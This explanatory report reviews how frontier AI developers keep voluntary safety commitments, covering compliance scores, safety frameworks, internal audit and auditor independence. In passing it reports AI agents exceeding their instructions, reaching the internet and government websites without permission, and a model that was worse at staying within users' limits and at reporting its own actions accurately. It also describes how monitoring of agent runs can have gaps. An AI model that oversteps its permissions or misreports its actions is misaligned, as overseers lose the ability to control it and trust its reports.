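In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every item independently. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

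| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in 2026 are in the table, and they average about 71%. (The sixth, xAI, had not signed the 2023 commitments.)

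Every company reported its model's capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average score was 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

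A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. The study also cannot show that the promises changed companies' behaviour; OpenAI, for example, was already red-teaming its models before it promised to.

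Some of the commitments were too vague to score with confidence. For example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what would count. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show a company has met them, and that companies publish that evidence. The 2026 accord improves on the earlier commitments by including deadlines, but its promise of "robust internal controls" is about as vague as the 2023 promises.

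### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained what it would do if a model reached them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

It is easy to check whether a company has published its framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not done so by late 2025.

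Most of the safety frameworks that companies published were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods, but a company that copied the best existing practices of its peers would have scored 54%.

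These grades cover what the frameworks promise, not whether companies follow them, so a developer could score badly and still keep every promise it made. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

### The newest indices

Two regular indices now compare developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

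The scores fell partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025 and added companies they had not scored before. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training. It stopped doing so in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

A high transparency score is weak evidence of safety, since a company could earn points for disclosing a risk test that its model had failed. IBM came first with 95, well ahead of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its models are much less capable and so probably less dangerous.

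The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, tries to judge companies' safety directly. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts used public documents and a survey of the companies to grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a C- for existential safety.

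Panel members could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and some have taken sides in the debate. Sneha Revanur, for instance, founded Encode, which is co-sponsoring California's proposal for mandatory audits. A panel of industry engineers might have given higher grades.

The panel also could not see inside the companies, so it had no way of knowing that OpenAI's safety tests were insecure. It collected evidence until June 3, 2026, and rated OpenAI the best of the nine companies at risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. By that date, OpenAI staff had seen models reaching the internet without permission, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. The panel may still have been right that OpenAI tested for more dangers than its rivals did.

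### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would stop training a dangerous model or hold back its release if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors were doing. It removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

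This is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic made the change openly. But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable largely because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to restore the commitment.

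Anthropic's policy allowed revisions, so changing it did not break it. The episode is better evidence about unilateral promises in general, because even the company with the highest grades for safety decided it could not keep this one while its rivals were free to continue. Supporters of regulation can reasonably cite Anthropic's explanation as an argument for binding all developers at once, which is close to what Amodei proposed four months later.

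### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and so did not need its own system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The model beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

Under the wording of the 2023 White House commitments, OpenAI had a fair case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The commitments covered only models that were more powerful overall than the existing frontier, and GPT-4.1 probably was not. But OpenAI itself decided whether the commitments covered the model, and without a system card outsiders had less evidence to challenge that decision.

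Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to defend. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025, calling it the company's most intelligent, and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. But people were already using the model and could have run into any dangerous behaviour the card would have described, even if the release was labelled experimental.

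### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, and its report appears in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

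Other staff had raised concerns about the company's security since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The employees were mostly worried about outsiders, including foreign governments, getting hold of OpenAI's technology, not about models getting out, but both kinds of warning describe a company putting speed ahead of security.

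OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some development and needed to improve its security faster, according to Yang's (2026) summary of the Times report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and reporters look for the warnings that turned out to be right. Any large company receives more warnings than its executives can act on. Still, the two employees named the same weakness that mattered in July, poor monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly went ahead because of a release date, which is the kind of pressure voluntary rules are supposed to protect safety from.

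### When OpenAI held models back

The best recent evidence for self-governance also comes from OpenAI. On September 28, 2026, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about what it might do without authorisation. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within users' limits and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

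A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

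No law forced OpenAI to do any of this, and it based the decision about GPT-6.1 on test results, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work. But the company was under unusual pressure, with state investigations over the break-in and its president due at the White House the next day. It could also sell GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier, in the meantime. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model when many people are watching and it has another one available, but not whether it would do so with a rival ahead and nobody paying attention.

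OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing after finding that its hacking ability might reach the "critical" level in the company's framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company then gave selected organisations access first and restricted the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

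People can read this release as evidence for or against relying on voluntary promises. OpenAI found a danger, delayed the model and added safeguards, as it had promised. But it also relied on its own judgement that the safeguards were good enough to release a model at the highest level of danger its framework recognises. The Future of Life Institute had already recommended that OpenAI take away its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

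OpenAI had shown similar caution in 2025, when it delayed a model that anyone would be able to download and modify. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Aidan Clark, who led the project, as saying "our bar for an open source model is high". A developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a mistake would have been permanent.

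### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries have much longer records of self-regulation, with very different results.

The US chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care program in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members agreed to follow codes of practice in areas such as pollution and accident prevention. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members were improving more slowly.

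King and Lenox also found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better image. The programme may not have made anyone worse, then, but it clearly let companies claim the credit without doing the work. In those years it required no outside inspection, and the association did not punish members who ignored the codes. (It later made outside certification compulsory.)

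American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other plants to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. It grades the plants confidentially, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a reactor down.

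Joseph Rees tells the institute's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. One of his cases shows how much the institute relied on the regulator. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's directors that the company's management was to blame, and its top executives left.

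Most observers consider the institute a success, since emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979. But the evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's, because every utility with a reactor joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission was tightening its own rules over the same period. The institute has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the commission had noticed.

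| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | None by outsiders required | Regular visits by institute staff and other plants' engineers | Some outside testing; companies due to hire auditors by December 31 |
| Penalties | None in practice | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, closure by the regulator | None under the accord; small fines under state laws and larger ones in the EU |
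| Competition | Strong | Weak, since most utilities had local monopolies | Very strong |
| Shared risk | Damage to the industry's image | A possible end to the industry | Probably serious, but untested |
| Measure of results | Toxic emissions | Emergency shutdowns, among others | None agreed |

The AI industry shares some of the nuclear industry's advantages. There are few frontier developers, they have the expertise to inspect one another, and a disaster at one could bring strict regulation on all of them. But an AI developer that falls short faces few penalties like a regulator's closure order or a higher insurance premium.

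Competition may be the hardest difference between the nuclear and AI industries to overcome. A utility in Ohio could teach one in Pennsylvania to run its reactor more safely without losing business, because they had different customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an engineer who inspected a rival's training methods would learn valuable secrets. Developers could use independent inspectors instead, but they would lose some of the peer pressure that made the nuclear institute's grades matter.

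### Evidence that would change minds

Sceptics of self-governance should become less sceptical if several companies, not only OpenAI, hold back models even when doing so hurts their business. A convincing case would be a developer that failed one of its own tests, then delayed its main product and let a rival take the lead, with no recent scandal to explain its caution.

Outside reviews of whether companies follow their safety frameworks would help too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that a company first turn its vague commitments into specific controls that a reviewer can check. For instance, a promise to "test models thoroughly before release" could become a rule that a named official must sign off a fixed list of tests before any model is released. If reviewers with access to the records found that companies had followed such rules through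 several releases, critics would have to take the promises more seriously.

Defenders of self-governance should change their minds if those records show companies releasing models that had crossed their own thresholds, or rewriting a threshold shortly before a model reached it. More cases like the reported exchange at OpenAI, in which executives put a release date ahead of a specific warning, would also be strong evidence against self-governance. A signatory missing the accord's deadlines would count heavily too, since hiring an auditor and writing minimum standards are among the easiest promises to keep.

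The most useful evidence would compare how often things go wrong at companies that have made a promise and at companies that have not, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. They could do this because US law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not the owner had joined Responsible Care. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so a fair test of self-governance may require a law that makes every developer report its incidents in the same way.

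## What can a company's own auditors do?

A developer's promises are easier to trust if someone inside the company checks whether colleagues keep them and can tell the board when they don't. Companies in other industries give this job to internal auditors. Frontier developers seem to have started hiring them only recently.

### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk according to the Three Lines Model, which comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies the model to AI. The first line is staff who do the work, such as researchers who train and test models. The second line is staff who set the rules on risk, advise the first line and monitor it. The third line is the internal auditors. They examine the other two lines and report to the board, usually through its audit committee,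 a group of directors who oversee the company's accounts, controls and auditors.

In a hacking test like OpenAI's in July, the first line would run the test, and the second line would respond to alerts and set the rules for isolating the test. Internal auditors would check whether the rules were good enough, whether staff followed them and whether anyone acted on the alerts.

Boards need this help because most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may leave out bad news. The executive in charge of risk tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises it on how much to trust that account.

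OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Internal auditors might have given the directors a second source of information, though Schuett concedes that it is hard to tell what difference they would have made. Even with better information, the board might not have been able to keep Altman out. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

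### Why a safety team is not an internal audit function

An internal auditor has to check the safety team's evaluations, among other things. Schuett lists several ways these evaluations can mislead. The company may not test for a certain danger, or a laboratory result may not hold in ordinary use. The people who built the model may also run the tests, and they have a reason to play down a bad result. The team that chose the tests is badly placed to notice these problems.

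A safety team also usually answers to executives, who can reorganise it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A head of internal audit should be harder to sideline, as long as the board, not the chief executive, sets their pay and decides whether to dismiss them.

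The internal teams that the White House accord requires could belong to either the second or the third line. Under the accord, they are supposed to check that controls work, which is an auditor's job. But according to Stan's account of the White House's December statement, they are supposed to monitor model safety.

### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett expects internal auditors to be especially useful for checking safety frameworks. Keeping a promise to pause development is very expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Auditors could sit in on the meetings, interview the staff and read the documents to find out whether the company seriously considered pausing.

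Internal auditors could also receive complaints from staff. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could instead have gone to an internal auditor, who could have told the board. That might not have been enough, since other employees reportedly did take security concerns to the board, and some were still dissatisfied.

The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and they may arise because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors.

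### Four design choices

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss what an internal audit team would examine, who would do the work, how often, and with what access. They base their conclusions on auditing standards and practice elsewhere, not on results from AI developers, so their ratings of cost and disruption are informed guesses.

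They divide the possible subjects of an audit into three layers:

| Layer | A typical question | Cost and disruption | How quickly findings go out of date | What the audit can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the filters still work when people try to get around them? | High | Quickly | Whether a thief could copy the model |
| Surrounding systems | Would monitoring catch a misbehaving agent, and could staff stop it? | Medium | Less quickly | How often the model misbehaves |
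| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Low | Slowly | Whether the technical controls work |

Governance audits are cheap, but they can give false reassurance. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written procedures, yet it left a known software flaw unrepaired, and hackers exploited it. Developers already pay outsiders to test their models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the other two layers. OpenAI's failures in July were mostly in the systems surrounding the model, and ordinary computer auditors already have many of the skills needed to check those.

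The head of internal audit chooses what to audit by ranking the company's risks, tracing how each could lead to harm and identifying the controls along that path. The board then approves a plan. Gomez and colleagues give an example plan that allots 100 days to auditing a developer's tests for dangerous hacking ability and 80 to auditing its incident response.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire a firm to do everything, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not believe them. A hired firm is quick to set up and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works. The British bank Monzo began with a hired firm in 2018, moved to a mixture, and by 2024 did most of the work itself. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixture for AI developers, with a permanent head of internal audit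 who brings in specialists and decides what they may see. However, a mixture can make people lose track of who is responsible for a finding.

Internal auditors usually audit high-risk areas every year and the rest every one to three years. This is slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer could release three models between annual audits. But a full audit every quarter would take up a lot of the safety staff's time with interviews and document requests. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing governance annually and a few fast-changing dangers more often, with a quick review lasting six to eight weeks after any incident. Software could test some controls continuously, though someone would have to audit the software. Revising the audit plan takes much less work than doing more audits, so a company has little reason to leave it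 unchanged all year.

Internal auditors normally have a right to see everything. At a frontier developer, that could include the model's weights, and each extra person with access makes theft a little easier. Gomez and colleagues propose safeguards such as time limits and "clean rooms", secure workspaces for examining sensitive material. Auditors can judge from policies and procedures whether a control is well designed, but they still need interviews, incident records and logs to find out whether it works. If the company withholds these, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

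### Which developers have internal auditors

When Schuett checked public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Job advertisements suggest that at least two now have one or are building one.

OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* describes a new team that will build internal audit "from the ground up". The job covers AI risks, including how the company governs and monitors its models and how humans oversee them. A companion advertisement, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers areas such as accounting, tax and payroll. Both jobs involve reporting to executives, regulators and the board. OpenAI lists them under Finance, but that may be only a label and doesn't establish who controls the team.

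The evidence about Anthropic mostly concerns financial reporting. Its job advertisement *Head of IT SOX*, which a job site removed in May 2026, was for a post in its internal audit team working on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a US financial reporting law. According to another copy of the advertisement, the post reports to a head of internal audit and would help the company prepare for its stock market listing. Another Anthropic advertisement sought someone to work with internal audit and other teams on controls for autonomous AI agents, including human approval of their changes. So Anthropic's auditors have some role in overseeing AI, but working on such controls is very different from auditing the Responsible Scaling Policy.

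Google and Meta are long-established listed companies and presumably have internal auditors, but those auditors may not examine the safety of frontier models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may push companies toward internal safety audits. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does the assessment.

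The board also has to understand the auditors' findings. Internal Auditor's *Lessons in Governance from OpenAI* observed that the directors who fired Altman seemed to have little background in corporate governance, and that a more varied board could have included people with audit and risk experience. Members of an audit committee, on the other hand, may know accounting but not AI. A developer could send safety findings to a separate committee, such as the one the accord asks each signatory to set up, as long as the auditors can still reach the full board.

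### Testing a claim about monitoring

Suppose a developer's managers tell the board that "all internal agent runs are monitored". A run is one task that an AI agent carries out inside the company. An internal auditor decides to test the claim for October.

The auditor needs a list of runs that doesn't come from the monitoring team, because that team can't list a run it never saw. She uses the computing records, which show every job on the company's servers, and finds 50,000 agent runs. She then looks for each one in the monitoring logs and finds entries for 48,800, which leaves 1,200 unexplained.

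She picks 120 of the 1,200 at random and investigates each:

- 70 crashed before the agent did anything.
- 32 were monitored, but the log gave them the wrong reference number.
- 18 ran with no monitoring at all.

If the sample is typical, about 180 of the month's gaps, or 15%, were unmonitored runs. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 110 and 260.

The 18 unmonitored runs are less than 1% of all runs, but 15 of them came from one team, which tests hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. Its software starts agents without starting the monitor. The auditor therefore checks all of that team's runs, not just a sample, because a missed warning there could do the most harm.

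She also compares in the other direction and finds 40 monitored runs that don't appear in the computing records. These ran on rented servers missing from her list. There may be unmonitored runs on those servers too, so she gets the rental company's bills and extends the list. Finally, because a log entry may show only that the monitor started, she checks a sample of the monitored runs to see whether the monitor worked throughout and whether a person read the alerts.

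She reports to the board committee that the claim is false, and gives the estimate, its range and the cause. She recommends changing the servers' software so that no agent can start without a monitor. The managers respond in writing, and a named executive takes responsibility for completing the repair by a set date. After that date she repeats the test.

### What insiders do better and worse

An internal auditor can repeat this test every month, while an outside auditor who visits once a year might not find the gap until almost a year after it appears. The internal auditor may also already know that the hacking team uses its own software, and can read the team's logs without sending them outside the company.

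She also has to go on working with the people she criticises, and may want a job in their department one day. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Their pay can add to the pressure. OpenAI's advertisements offer equity on top of a salary, so the auditors would gain if the company's value rose. The Illinois audit law forbids outside auditors to have a financial interest in the developer. (Outsiders who depend on a developer's fees face a similar temptation.)

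Internal auditors may also share their colleagues' mistaken beliefs. If everyone at a company thinks its test environment is sealed, the auditor may leave it out of the audit plan. Few people know both auditing and AI, and a recruit from the safety team could end up auditing controls he helped design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period to prevent this. Even an excellent internal audit does little for public trust, because the report normally goes to the board and outsiders can't tell whether the audit was rigorous.

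### How outside auditors can use internal work

An outside auditor can rely on internal auditors' work without repeating all of it. He can first consider whether they are competent and free from management's control, and then re-test a sample of their work. If they made several thousand checks during the year, he might choose 60 at random and redo them from the original records. If he finds no mistakes, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the checks were wrong, and he can rely on the rest for most purposes. If he finds several mistakes, he has to do much more of the testing himself.

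A random sample could easily miss a rare but dangerous mistake, so an internal auditor should also choose some checks deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a similar practice for evaluations, in which outsiders usually re-run tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The new results are unlikely to match the originals exactly, because a model can respond differently to the same test.

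A review gives weaker assurance when it relies on a company's work without re-testing it. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report was mostly of this kind, because METR relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. Its members are the companies that outsiders would assess, so they have an interest in keeping outside scrutiny modest. They are still right that outsiders can't do the daily work of checking thousands of runs. But internal and outside auditors need to coordinate, because otherwise, as Schuett warns, the board may get overlapping reports on some subjects and none on others. For example, internal auditors could check monitoring every month,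 and outsiders could re-test a sample once a year. Outsiders should also cover what insiders are worst placed to judge, including whether executives pressured the internal auditors and whether the board acted on those auditors' findings.

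## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

Outside auditors often depend on fees, future work or access to records from the companies they examine. This gives even an honest auditor a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to get an outside audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about $500 on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors and factory owners said that $200 to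 $300 could buy a report. At those prices, some auditors presumably took no measurements.

The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system. Of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they put 233 into the new system at random for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
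2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

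In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the factories they had been assigned than at the ones that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest people.

Average emissions from factories in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a median factory to the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit.

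Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checks the readings, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with re-checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, an assigned auditor may skip them.

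### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a licence and technical qualifications. The regulator could take away the licence of anyone who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet more than a quarter of audits contained false results. The threat of losing a licence did little, and the regulator barely read the reports because it assumed they were wrong. Schemes in which developers choose among licensed verifiers, as under Fathom's model legislation, could fail in the same way.

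Encouragingly, the auditors improved when their incentives did. An AI audit system may not need unusually principled auditors if it stops rewarding leniency.

Copying the experiment in AI auditing would be difficult, though. A factory has a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. An AI auditor often has to judge whether a company's reasoning is sound, and a lenient auditor could use gentler words or ask a narrower question without writing anything false. Re-checks would catch invented test results but might miss this leniency.

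There are also few frontier developers and few organisations able to audit them. An auditor who invented results at ten factories had about a 90% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. If an overseer re-checked one AI audit in five, an auditor with one client would face a 20% chance of a re-check each year.

Honest reports would not necessarily change what developers do, either. Factories cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, but the White House accord contains no penalties. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other industries.

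### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years while Enron hid its debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing the client. But the partners in Houston who handled the account had much more to lose, and some of Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building. An auditing firm can therefore look financially independent of a client when the people doing the audit are not.

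Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a non-profit board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board decides who may do these audits, investigates them and sets fines. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

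The Federal Aviation Administration let some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf, even though Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their careers. Crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and congressional investigators later found that some of these employees had not passed safety concerns on to the agency. In 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over who could do this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the employees doing it.

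### The evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the rate at which their models improve, and that outsiders should be able to confirm this. Each frontier developer would host a team of evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training methods. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its rivals followed.

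Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic has given the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, Akinai (2026) reports for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

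METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can require METR to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei said in September that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial part of this standard. According to its website, it is funded by donations and has never accepted money from an AI company. But it accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

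Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will look for flaws in Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building up this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

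Accenture's independence is harder to defend than METR's. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it gains when customers trust models like Anthropic's. Andersen had a similar conflict when it sold consulting to Enron, which it also audited. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it separated from the firm before Enron collapsed.) But Accenture is far larger than METR and much less likely to need Anthropic's business to survive.

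### What METR was allowed to publish

An early test of these terms came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. That speedup is part of Amodei's case for slowing down.

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

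Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If a method speeds up AI research, publishing it would help rivals move faster when Amodei wants the industry to move more slowly. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, especially where that evidence is ambiguous.

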